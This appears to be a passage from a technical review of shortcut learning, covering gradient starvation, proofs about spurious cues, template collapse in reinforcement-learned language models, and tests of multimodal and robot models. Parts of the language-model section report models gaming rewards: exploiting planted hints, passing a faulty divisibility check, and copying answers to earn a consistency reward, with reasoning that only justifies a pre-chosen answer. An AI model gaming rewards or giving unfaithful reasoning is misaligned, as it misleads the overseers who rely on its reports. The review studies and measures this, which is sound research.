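which means that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one under certain conditions. The network must be so wide that it behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, the two features must overlap slightly in the examples, and training must include a small penalty on large weights.

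If gradient starvation causes the problem, keeping the gradient from shrinking should let the network learn the neglected feature. The logistic loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. They tested it on coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The colour matched the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy. The new penalty raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

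The penalised network still responded to colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, as expected of models that follow a misleading cue. The penalised network had also learned the shapes and was less confident about the colour, so the shapes could override it.

This experiment has two limitations. The team tuned the penalty on the test data. Also, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, which made colour more predictive in training as well as easier to learn. The experiment therefore can't show which of these led the network to use colour.

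Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows. Learning to follow them does no harm in itself, but training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess. Gradient starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature will hold in future data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that are only accidents of the training set.

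### Core strength against cue strength

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, worked out when a simple non-linear network favours the spurious feature over the core one. In their artificial images, one patch contains the core feature, with strength $b_c$ and a sign that always matches the label. Another contains the spurious feature, with strength $b_s$ and a sign that matches the label in a fraction $a$ of the training images. The remaining patches are noise, and the patches can appear in any order.

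The network applies a set of filters $w_j$ to every patch $x^{(p)}$, cubes the results and adds them up:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \sum_p \langle w_j, x^{(p)} \rangle^3.$$

Let $x_t$ now stand for how closely a filter matches one of the two features at step $t$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Early in training, the match grows roughly as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A\, x_t^2.$$

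In the theorem, the coefficient $A$ lies between $a\,b_c^3$ and $b_c^3$ for the core feature, and between $(2a-1)\,b_s^3$ and $a\,b_s^3$ for the cue. The cubes come from the network's cubic units. The factor $2a-1$ is the majority's share minus the minority's, because the minority examples offset part of the majority's effect on the cue.

The squared term amplifies differences in how quickly features are learned. A filter that already matches a feature well improves faster, so growth is slow for a long time and then very fast. If the matches to two features start equal and one feature has twice the coefficient of the other, the match to the slower feature has only doubled by the time the match to the faster one surges.

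Comparing the slowest possible growth of one feature with the fastest possible growth of the other gives two conditions. The cue wins if

$$b_c^3 < b_s^3\,(2a-1),$$

and the core feature wins if $b_c > b_s$. Between these limits the theorem does not decide the outcome. The first condition is equivalent to $b_c/b_s < (2a-1)^{1/3}$, which gives the following thresholds:

| Majority share $a$ | Cue wins if $b_c/b_s$ is below | Undecided range of $b_c/b_s$ |
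|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.585 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.843 | 0.843 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.965 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.993 to 1 |

In Waterbirds, the background matches the label in 95% of training images, and the network learns the background first even if the core feature is only 4% weaker. If the match rate were 60%, the background would be certain to be learned first only if the core feature were more than 40% weaker. Balancing the data therefore gives a weak core feature a much better chance of being learned first.

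The theorem is less precise than the decimals suggest. Its bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and its data model assumes that the core feature is much weaker than the cue. In the undecided range, the random starting weights may also matter, because a filter's growth depends on them as well as on $A$.

When the cue dominates, the network's predictions at the end of this early period follow the cue alone. Its average accuracy is $a$, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. The fully trained ResNet50 of Sagawa and colleagues did better than that on Waterbirds, perhaps because it learned about the birds later in training. At $a = 0.5$, the initial pull towards the cue disappears, and Deng and colleagues used this in a training method that starts with a small balanced subset.

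### The XOR proof: a head start, then suppression

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026), LaBonte and Muthukumar followed a more standard network through a longer stretch of training. XOR ("exclusive or") is a classic task that no linear rule can solve. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are equal. Knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the label. The third number is the cue, which matches the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are coin flips.

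The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and both layers learn together from fresh batches of examples. In earlier proofs, the layers were often trained separately or the network was treated as nearly linear. The new proof still requires small random starting weights, a small learning rate, a suitable number of hidden units, large batches, and a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows.

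Under these conditions, accuracy on the majority approaches 100% and accuracy on the exceptions approaches zero. In one version of the result, this happens after about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the cue were absent. The cue therefore prevents the network from learning XOR from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough.

Training goes through three phases. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight on the cue and an outgoing weight to the answer, and both start with random signs. If the signs disagree, the unit pushes the answer in the wrong direction. In the first phase, which is very short, training flips the sign of the cue weight in these units so that the two signs match.

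In the second phase, the cue weights grow exponentially. The weights that serve XOR grow at a comparable percentage rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For inputs of 10,000 numbers, that is a factor of 100. XOR lags in this phase only because of the cue's head start. By the end of the phase, the network's answer matches the cue on nearly every input.

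Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of the training. The network is now confident about the majority, so the cue's growth slows, and the gradient towards XOR shrinks exponentially as that confidence rises. This gradient starvation keeps the shortcut in place, but the network already relied on the cue before starvation set in.

The outcome may differ when the share of exceptions stays fixed. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the cue weights first overshot and then shrank, and with enough exceptions several units learned XOR around step 500. The units split between the cue and XOR, and the network never entirely stopped using the cue.

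LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this recovery only for a simplified network with a single unit. After the cue has settled, the XOR weight grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The first factor, $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, is the same reduced pull as in the opening example, which is 0.095 with 5% exceptions. The full rate is about 0.28 with 5% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. In this model, recovery is still possible when exceptions are rare, but it can take longer than any realistic training run.

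### When the true cue is hard to read

These theories imply that a network should ignore a shortcut if the core feature is easy enough. In September 2026, *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley) tested this with models that predict a video's sound. In each video, a handwritten digit moved in one of eight directions, and the direction determined the sound. Each direction always had its own colour in training, but colours were random in the test.

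When the digit moved a long way across a clean picture, the model's sound matched the true direction every time. When the digit moved about a third as far and the frames were noisy, accuracy fell to 0.21, not far above the 0.125 expected from guessing. Both models were perfect on test videos that kept the training colours.

The team trained a model of the same kind with an added penalty for changing its answer when the colour changed, and it reached 0.995 on the harder motion. So the harder motion was still readable, but standard training had not used it. The experiment changed distance and noise together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

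Colour and direction matched perfectly in these training videos, so the data did not favour motion over colour, but the first model still used motion. In a simpler setting without images, Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the true signal in small steps and found that reliance on the shortcut fell gradually as the signal grew stronger. Breaking the link between cue and event multiplied the error by 263 with the weakest signal and by 2.7 with the strongest.

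They also varied the length of training, again in the simpler setting. The table gives the squared error after the link was broken:

| Cue matches the event | 400 steps | 1,500 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0099 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |
| 99% | 0.0519 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 |
| 100% | 0.1046 | 0.1131 | 0.1320 |

(The match rates cover only the deliberately linked examples; chance matches among the rest make the first two slightly higher.) Longer training removed nearly all of the shortcut when the data contained some exceptions, as the opening example would suggest, but made it worse when there were none. Increasing the number of weights from 2,700 to 1.1 million at perfect correlation left the error about the same.

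### Where in the network the shortcut sits

If a shortcut were confined to one layer, engineers could repair that layer. To look for such a location, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided each network into six blocks. They trained some blocks on clean data, in which the shortcut cue was uninformative, and the others on skewed data, in which the cue nearly always matched the label. They trained all the blocks at the same time so that each could adapt to its neighbours.

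The experiments used four network designs and three kinds of cue: small digits stamped on photographs of everyday objects, the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and a link between gender and hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. A ResNet-18 misclassified 2.1% of clean test images when trained on clean Waterbirds data and 18.2% when trained on strongly skewed data.

No single block accounted for all of this. Earlier blocks mostly made the cue available to later ones, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call encoding. Where encoding happened depended on the cue. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the stamped digits. For the portraits, the fifth block accounted for roughly 59% to 65% of the encoding in all four designs.

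The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the "forgetting" of core features, depending on the network and the dataset. That is, training only the last layer on clean data, on top of blocks trained on skewed data, avoided that share of the extra errors. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because most of the information about the core feature must have survived in the earlier blocks, and the last layer had failed to use it.

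With the stamped digits and the bird backgrounds, training the last layer on skewed data did almost no harm if all the earlier blocks had learned from clean data. The shortcut needed both earlier blocks that made the cue prominent and a last layer that relied on it. Tsoy and Konstantinov also found that the effects of freezing particular blocks or changing their learning rates depended on where in the network these two processes took place, so a repair that suits one design and dataset may not suit another.

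### What the simple models leave out

The networks in these main experiments on layers were pretrained on ImageNet, so they presumably had useful features for birds and faces before they saw a skewed example. The proofs by Deng and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar start from small random weights, so the network has to learn both features from scratch. This difference may help explain why real networks usually do better on the exceptions than the zero accuracy the proofs predict. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained networks from scratch, the first layer also helped encode the cue, which it hardly did in the pretrained networks.

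The proofs also cover only one cue and one core feature, each with a fixed strength, whereas photographs contain many cues at once. Xu and colleagues gave a model four cues that each predicted the event perfectly, and found that making it insensitive to three of them did not help, because it used the fourth. When each cue was only partly reliable, making the model insensitive to some of them did reduce the error.

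The models also cover only training on labels. Some language models are instead trained with a reward for the final answer, which may likewise do little to improve their reasoning once an easier route earns the reward.

The hardest remaining problem is measuring how strong a feature is. The researcher chooses $b_c$ and $b_s$ in an artificial image, but there is no obvious way to measure the strength of the gull or the forest in a photograph of a gull in a forest. The answer would probably depend on the network and what it had already learned. The inequality of Deng and colleagues explains why a network can learn a core feature much less than a shortcut that is only slightly stronger, but engineers cannot yet use it to predict which cue a network will pick up from a new collection of photographs.

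## Template answers in language and multimodal models

A classifier gives one label per input, so its reliance on a shortcut produces errors that can be counted once the cue no longer matches the label. A language model often writes a page of reasoning before its answer, and that reasoning can be a template that hardly depends on the question. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem when the final answer is still right. Measuring the variety of the text doesn't reveal it either, because a model can word the same empty reasoning in many ways.

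### Template collapse

In *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues call this failure template collapse. They trained language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The tasks included Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets in a small warehouse), FrozenLake (crossing ice to a goal without falling into a hole), mathematics, web shopping and programming. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move or answer.

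Two quantities separate variety from dependence. Let $X$ be the input, meaning everything the model has read when it starts to reason, and let $Z$ be the reasoning it writes. The entropy $H(Z)$ measures in bits how unpredictable the text is. A choice among eight equally likely texts has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The within-input diversity $H(Z \mid X)$ is the unpredictability that remains once the input is known. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is how much the text reveals about the input:

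$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid x)}{p(z)}.$$

Suppose there are four equally likely inputs and eight possible texts. The table shows four ways a model could behave, with all values in bits:

| Behaviour | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight texts can follow any input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Each input has its own two texts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each input has its own single text | 0 | 2 | 2 |
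| The same text follows every input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, each input has two equally likely texts, so knowing the input leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the text. Each text has probability 1/2 given its input and 1/8 overall, so the ratio in the formula is 4 and the mutual information is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

Total entropy is 3 bits in both the first row, which shows template collapse, and the second, which shows what a developer would want. Within-input diversity is even more misleading, because it is higher in the collapsed model. Developers who watch only entropy during training would notice the repetition in the last row but miss the template collapse in the first.

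### Matching reasoning to its input

Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information from texts that training already produces, because summing over all possible reasoning texts is infeasible. They take a batch of $P$ inputs with several reasoning texts for each, and compute the probability the model assigns to each text after each of the $P$ inputs. A text counts as matched if it is most probable after the input that produced it. When reasoning no longer depends on the input, the share of matched texts falls to $1/P$, or 1.6% for 64 inputs.

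A second version also uses the size of the difference. For a text $Z_i$ written in response to input $X_i$, it takes

$$\log p(Z_i \mid X_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z_i \mid X_j)$$

and averages this over the texts, usually after dividing by their length. The difference is zero if every input makes the text equally likely. Before that division, it can never exceed $\log P$, so a small batch cannot reveal a large amount of mutual information.

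Without any remedy, the share of matches fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, one version of the measure had a modest but positive rank correlation with task success (+0.39), while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. Checking the format could not replace the measure, because some runs produced almost perfectly formatted output with low mutual information.

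A high score doesn't prove that the reasoning is good, because a text that copied out the puzzle and then added boilerplate would also be easy to match to its input.

### When all attempts earn the same reward

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which the model's attempts all earn similar rewards. If attempt $g$ earns $R_g$ and the average for that input is $\bar R$, the attempt's contribution to the update is weighted by $R_g - \bar R$. When every attempt at a puzzle fails in the same way, these weights are all zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. This is one reason to have a model imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. The size of the update from an input is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. Gradient starvation in classifiers is similar, but there the gradient shrinks because the model is confidently right,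 not because all its attempts fail.

Training recipes usually add two terms for stability, a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied output. Both apply equally to every input. The team sorted inputs into six groups by the variance of their rewards and measured how strongly the task and the added terms each pushed the model. The push from the task grew with the variance, while that from the added terms stayed flat. When the variance is low, the added terms dominate and, on this account, reduce the differences between the model's answers to different inputs.

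That explanation fits the bonus for variety better than it fits the penalty, because a penalty that holds a model near its starting point should also preserve its initial dependence on the input. In one set of runs, adjusting either term kept the mutual information stable, but in a wider comparison such adjustments rarely raised it.

The evidence for the role of reward variance is more direct. The team trained four Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the inputs ranked by reward variance. The model trained on the highest quarter solved 21.1% of test puzzles and scored 0.95 on the measure of input dependence, while the one trained on the lowest quarter solved 11.0% and scored 0.73. Input dependence fell with each lower quarter. The success rate mostly did too, but the model trained on the third-highest quarter solved 10.7%, slightly less than the one trained on the lowest.

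The proposed remedy skips the uninformative inputs. Before each update, the method ranks the inputs by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. If eight inputs had variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, it would keep only the first two.

Filtering raised the best success rate of Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. The model was trained with PPO, a common training algorithm. Results on two arithmetic and mathematics tasks, already above 92%, barely changed. The size of the gain depends on the set-up. When the team varied how the same 128 attempts per update were split between different puzzles and repeated attempts at each puzzle, filtering added between 3 and 9 points on Sokoban.

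Filtering can also reduce performance. On FrozenLake with another algorithm, GRPO, it lowered the best success rate by 3 points. The inputs in that test all had similar reward variance, so the filter discarded useful data more or less at random. Filtering also stopped helping when the ice was slippery enough to make at least 80% of moves random, because luck then produced most of the variance.

The measure of input dependence is a useful warning sign but a poor target by itself, because it can fall while success rises. In one comparison, keeping only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% but lowered the measure from 0.83 to 0.20.

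### Answers chosen before the reasoning

A model's reasoning can closely match the question and still play no part in producing the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such cases in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, using three models with three to four billion parameters. In the first setting, they included the correct answer in the prompt and presented it as a Stanford professor's opinion. In the second, they trained models on mathematics problems whose index number was the answer. In the third, they rewarded models for any number divisible by five as well as for the correct answer. They also built equivalent settings for questions about computer code.

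In the first two settings, a response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. In the third, it counted as a shortcut if the answer passed the faulty check but failed the proper one.

To find when a model settles on its answer, one study cut off the model's reasoning after each step and inserted a marker that forced it to answer immediately. The study then measured the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. Low entropy meant that the model had committed to an answer, whether or not the answer was right. In faithful responses, commitment grew gradually during the reasoning. In shortcut responses, it was often high from the start, so the remaining steps could only justify an answer already chosen.

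For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, this measure separated shortcut from faithful responses with an AUC of 0.78 for the professor's hint, 0.87 for the index numbers and more than 0.9 for the faulty reward. The AUC was lower on code, at 0.64 for the professor's hint and 0.77 for the other two, perhaps because code answers are longer and their first symbol is less informative.

Shortcuts were hard to detect from the written reasoning. When GPT-4o checked the same mathematics responses for them, its F1 scores were between 0.60 and 0.64. (F1 combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of alarms that were correct.) The commitment measure scored 0.73 to 0.91, but the researchers had set its alarm threshold using labelled examples, which gave it an advantage. A model may also commit early because the question is easy. The mathematics problems in this experiment were all difficult, so the same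 threshold would probably raise many false alarms on simple ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two leading reward models, which score responses and can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Of the mathematics responses these models accepted, the share with correct answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the share with faithful reasoning. Training on such scores could therefore strengthen the shortcut.

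### Examples that teach the answer and not the reasoning

Some training examples may encourage shortcuts more than others. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for them in each example's gradient, its pull on the weights. The first sign is low alignment. They compute the cosine $A$ between an example's gradient and the average gradient on a small validation set that requires the proper reasoning. A low value means that learning from the example would do little for the validation problems, or would make the model worse at them. The second sign is concentration on the answer. This is the share $R$ of the gradient's size that comes from the words of the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning before it. With the thresholds they chose, the two signs combine into

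$$S = \max(0,\; 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\; R - 0.5),$$

and each example receives the weight $e^{-3S}$. An example with no alignment and 80% of its gradient on the answer has $S = 0.6$ and a weight of about 0.17.

The method also edits the gradients. It halves the part that comes from the answer when that part dominates, and it removes the component along the validation gradient when the cosine between the example's gradient and the validation gradient is below 0.3. Removing that component makes sense when the cosine is negative, but when it is between 0 and 0.3, the method removes the useful component.

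The team tested this on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether $a + b$ is at least 10, but 70% of the training examples followed the false rule "$a$ is at least 5". On test questions where the false rule gives the wrong answer, average accuracy over the three tasks was 19.4% with standard training and 87.9% with the team's method. Reweighting or gradient editing alone reached about 40%, and the best competing method reached 54.6%.

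These gains are large, but the setting was very favourable. The model had 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the small models in the other experiments, and all 500 validation examples followed the true rule. Some of the training labels were also wrong, since the false rule gives "yes" for 6 + 1, so the experiment mixes shortcut learning with label errors. It doesn't show that the two signs would pick out harmful examples among correct solutions written for a large model.

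### What a reward for the final answer can miss

Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision also checks the steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, derive a lower limit on the out-of-distribution error of a model that outcome supervision has taught to use a shortcut. Let $\eta$ be the share of possible problems on which the shortcut agrees with proper reasoning, and let $\delta$ be the smallest average loss the model can have on the rest. Then

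$$\text{out-of-distribution error} \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,\delta.$$

If the shortcut works on 80% of problems and the loss on the others is at least 0.5, the error is at least 0.1. This limit does not depend on the number of training examples, so adding more problems of the same kind would not lower it.

The bound rests on strong assumptions. On the training data, proper reasoning must add nothing to the prediction of the reward once the shortcut is known. Waterbirds would fail this condition, because the bird's appearance settles the 5% of cases that the background gets wrong. The shortcut must also be much easier to learn than the reasoning. Finally, the proof assumes a model that uses only the shortcut. The bound then follows almost immediately, since such a model must fail where the shortcut fails. Showing that training produces such a model is harder. The paper shows that a shortcut-only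 solution can earn the reward, then appeals to the general tendency of training to favor easy features. But real networks often use both features, and exceptions in the data can slowly restore the core one.

The team took 472 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them with changed rules. For instance, if addition comes before multiplication, $2 + 3 \times 4$ equals 20 instead of 14. The shortcut is to keep using the familiar rules.

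| Model | Supervision | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Outcome-trained models often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated by the old one. Process supervision made little difference under the usual rules but a large difference under the changed rules. Chen and colleagues also found that, with outcome supervision, the drop in accuracy under the changed rules was 30 points for the smaller Qwen model and 36 for the larger, and they suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. In relative terms, though, both models lost about 45% of their accuracy.

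The table doesn't show how the models performed before either kind of training. They had learned the usual order of operations long before reward training, so outcome supervision may have failed to change an existing tendency rather than created a new one.

### Changing a question and changing it back

Tests like these take work to build because someone has to supply the right answer to every changed problem. Double counterfactual consistency, from *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require those answers. The model answers a question, changes a premise and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. The first and third answers should agree.

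Three boxes of four apples hold 12 apples. If each box held five, there would be 15. Changing the number back to four should give 12 again. This check compares the model's first and last answers, so it requires no answer key, but a model that makes the same mistake both times will also pass.

Lin and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, most models had higher accuracy than consistency, and the team suspects that they had memorised solutions. On CruxEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, consistency was generally higher than accuracy.

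An inconsistent result doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. In several of the failures the researchers examined, the model had not undone its own change correctly. In another, a small Llama model got even the first question wrong after evaluating 55 ≥ 63 as true. Conversely, a model that answered "12" to everything would pass the check, so agreement between the first and third answers is informative only if the second answer changes when it should.

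The check can also filter responses if the model retries until the two answers agree, which took about four attempts on average. Filtering improved most models' results on versions of GSM8K with an added condition or irrelevant information. Qwen models improved with instructions alone, but not when the prompt included worked examples, which disrupted their usual way of reasoning. On altered CruxEval problems, filtering helped the Llama models and hurt the others. On ordinary GSM8K, it added little or nothing beyond the effect of the worked examples.

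Using the check as a reward brings back the original problem, because the model writes all three answers in one text and can earn the reward by copying the first answer into the third. Lin and colleagues found that they had to stop training early to prevent this. Generating the three answers separately also prevents the copying, but takes more compute.

### Answering from expectation instead of the image

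A multimodal model can describe a picture plausibly while making little use of the image, because it has already learned that birds have two wings and basketballs are orange. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* with PriVE-Bench, which pairs ordinary images with altered ones that contradict such expectations. Its 1,469 altered images cover missing parts, unusual numbers of parts, changed fashion logos, everyday objects with the wrong attributes, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. They scored each answer as correct, as the answer one would expect without the picture, or as something else.

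| Model | Correct, ordinary images | Correct, altered images | Expected answer, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% |

Counting was hardest. Averaged over the eight models in the study, 77.9% of answers to counting questions about altered images followed the expectation.

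The last column slightly overstates the models' bias. Many of the questions were yes-or-no, where a wrong answer is nearly always the expected one, so a model that could not see the altered detail would also look biased. The drop in accuracy from ordinary to altered images is better evidence, and was at least 21 points for every model. The prompts also mentioned the usual expectation before each question, which made the test harsher than ordinary use. All eight models date from 2025, so the percentages do not describe the best current models.

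A magnified view of the relevant region raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on altered images by 11.8 points, and a cropped view raised GPT-5's by 4.5. Both views lowered accuracy for five of the six open models, and the better view added only half a point for the sixth, which suggests that the open models had not merely overlooked the altered detail. Showing the ordinary and altered images side by side raised accuracy for seven of the eight models, by up to 11.4 points, but lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 8 points. Sun and colleagues used the known location of the altered region to create these views, so a model that had to find the region itself would probably gain less.

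### Robots that ignore the instruction

In robotics, a model can neglect the language input. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from the input of three such models trained on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. They then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but changes the instruction to a different task that is possible in the same scene, such as picking up an object that was previously part of the background.

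| Model | LIBERO, with instruction | LIBERO, no instruction | LIBERO-CF, did the new task | LIBERO-CF, did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% score overstates how well it follows instructions. The model almost never carried out a new instruction and usually performed the task it had learned for that scene instead. Lack of skill explains only part of this failure, because removing the object used in the old task raised average success on one group of new instructions from 20% to 40%.

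The researchers also strengthened the influence of the instruction without retraining the model. They compute one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{with}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{without}}$, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary behaviour. Raising it to 1.5 increased π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, and to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied the second movement. π0.5 still performed the old task more often than the new one.

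A few demonstrations of the neglected instructions did more. On a real robot arm trained with 20 demonstrations of each main task, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials on four other tasks. One demonstration of each raised this to 8, and two raised it to 22. When Fang and colleagues added the exaggerated difference, these counts rose to 8, 20 and 30 respectively. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the robot could already do much of what it was asked and needed examples in which the instruction mattered.

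### When a template is harmless

In most of LIBERO, the scene shows which task to do, so a policy can do well while ignoring the instruction. The ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal group, however, share a single scene, so a policy that always did the same task would succeed about 10% of the time. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored 10.0% and 10.2% on this group.

Low mutual information is therefore a fault only if the task requires more. If all four inputs in the earlier example needed the same response, a model with $I(X;Z) = 0$ would be right every time. Mutual information can also be high when the wording is fixed. A program that checks invoices might always write "the items add up to [sum], the stated total is [total]", and the figures would still identify the invoice. Similarly, if a fake-image detector explains every verdict with a stock phrase about lighting, the phrase is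 a problem only if it also appears when the lighting is normal.

Shorter reasoning is an ambiguous sign of template collapse for the same reason. Wang and colleagues interpret a steady fall in reasoning length as a symptom, but the length also fell in a Sokoban run that used their remedy. Some of the shortening may come from a model leaving out steps it no longer needs.

A template that is harmless now can become harmful without any change to the model. For example, a robot that has only had one task in a kitchen can safely ignore its instructions until someone asks it to do a different task there.

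## How shortcuts are detected

Researchers found most of the shortcuts described so far by suspecting a particular cue and building a test around it. Fang and colleagues, for example, tested whether robots were ignoring their instructions by removing the instructions. Detection methods differ mainly in how much the tester has to know beforehand. Some require a named cue and a record of where it occurs, others need only a list of candidate cues, and a few can start without either. They also differ in whether they identify the cues a model could use or only those it does use.

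### Accuracy by group

A tester who can name the cue and label it in the test images can compare the model's accuracy across groups. The test set usually contains equal numbers of each combination of cue and label. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, ran this test on networks that they had trained on deliberately skewed data. For comparison, they trained other networks on balanced or nearly balanced data. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points:

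| Task | Cue | Network | Gap, skewed training | Gap, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | Vision transformer | 42 | 6 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex | ResNet50 | 41 | 12 |
| Blond hair | Gender | ResNet50 | 28 | 5 |
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue | Hospital | ResNet50 | 40 | 28 |

The last row shows how the test can mislead. The tumour network had a gap of 28 points even with nearly balanced training data, so the skew may account for only a small part of the 40-point gap. Perhaps some hospitals' tissue samples are harder to classify. A tester without the comparison network might have blamed the whole gap on a shortcut.

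Group accuracy also can't separate cues that occur together. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of chest X-rays on which pacemakers and text markers usually appear together. If a model fails when both are missing, its accuracy doesn't show which one it was using.

Changing the training data gives stronger evidence of a shortcut, as it did for the pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) uses two subsets of a chest X-ray collection. Patients with and without the disease differed in age by about a decade in the first subset and were roughly the same age in the second. If a model's errors follow age more closely after training on the first subset than on the second, it has probably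 learned the link between age and disease. This test requires retraining, so it doesn't help a hospital that has bought a finished model.

### Removing only the suspected cue

Counterfactual editing directly tests whether a trained model relies on a suspected cue. The tester changes that cue in an image, keeps everything else the same, and runs the model on both versions. The simplest measure is the number of predictions that change.

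Weng and colleagues used this approach to test whether networks relied on pacemakers to diagnose an enlarged heart. They edited X-rays with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model adds some noise to an X-ray and then removes it, while a separate classifier trained to recognise pacemakers guides the result towards an image without one. At each step, a mask limits the changes to the region that is already changing, to protect the rest of the anatomy. The same procedure can add a pacemaker.

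The team trained three networks on data with different links between pacemakers and enlarged hearts. Instead of counting changed predictions, they measured the average absolute change in the network's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Share of enlarged hearts with a pacemaker | Share of other hearts with a pacemaker | AUC, same mix as in training | AUC, balanced test | Change in confidence after editing |
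|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

There was no reason for the third network to use pacemakers, but its confidence still changed by 0.12 on average, because any edit disturbs an image slightly and absolute changes can't cancel out. Averaging the signed changes separates the networks better. On average, removing a pacemaker lowered the first network's score by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26, while both averages for the third network were within 0.02 of zero.

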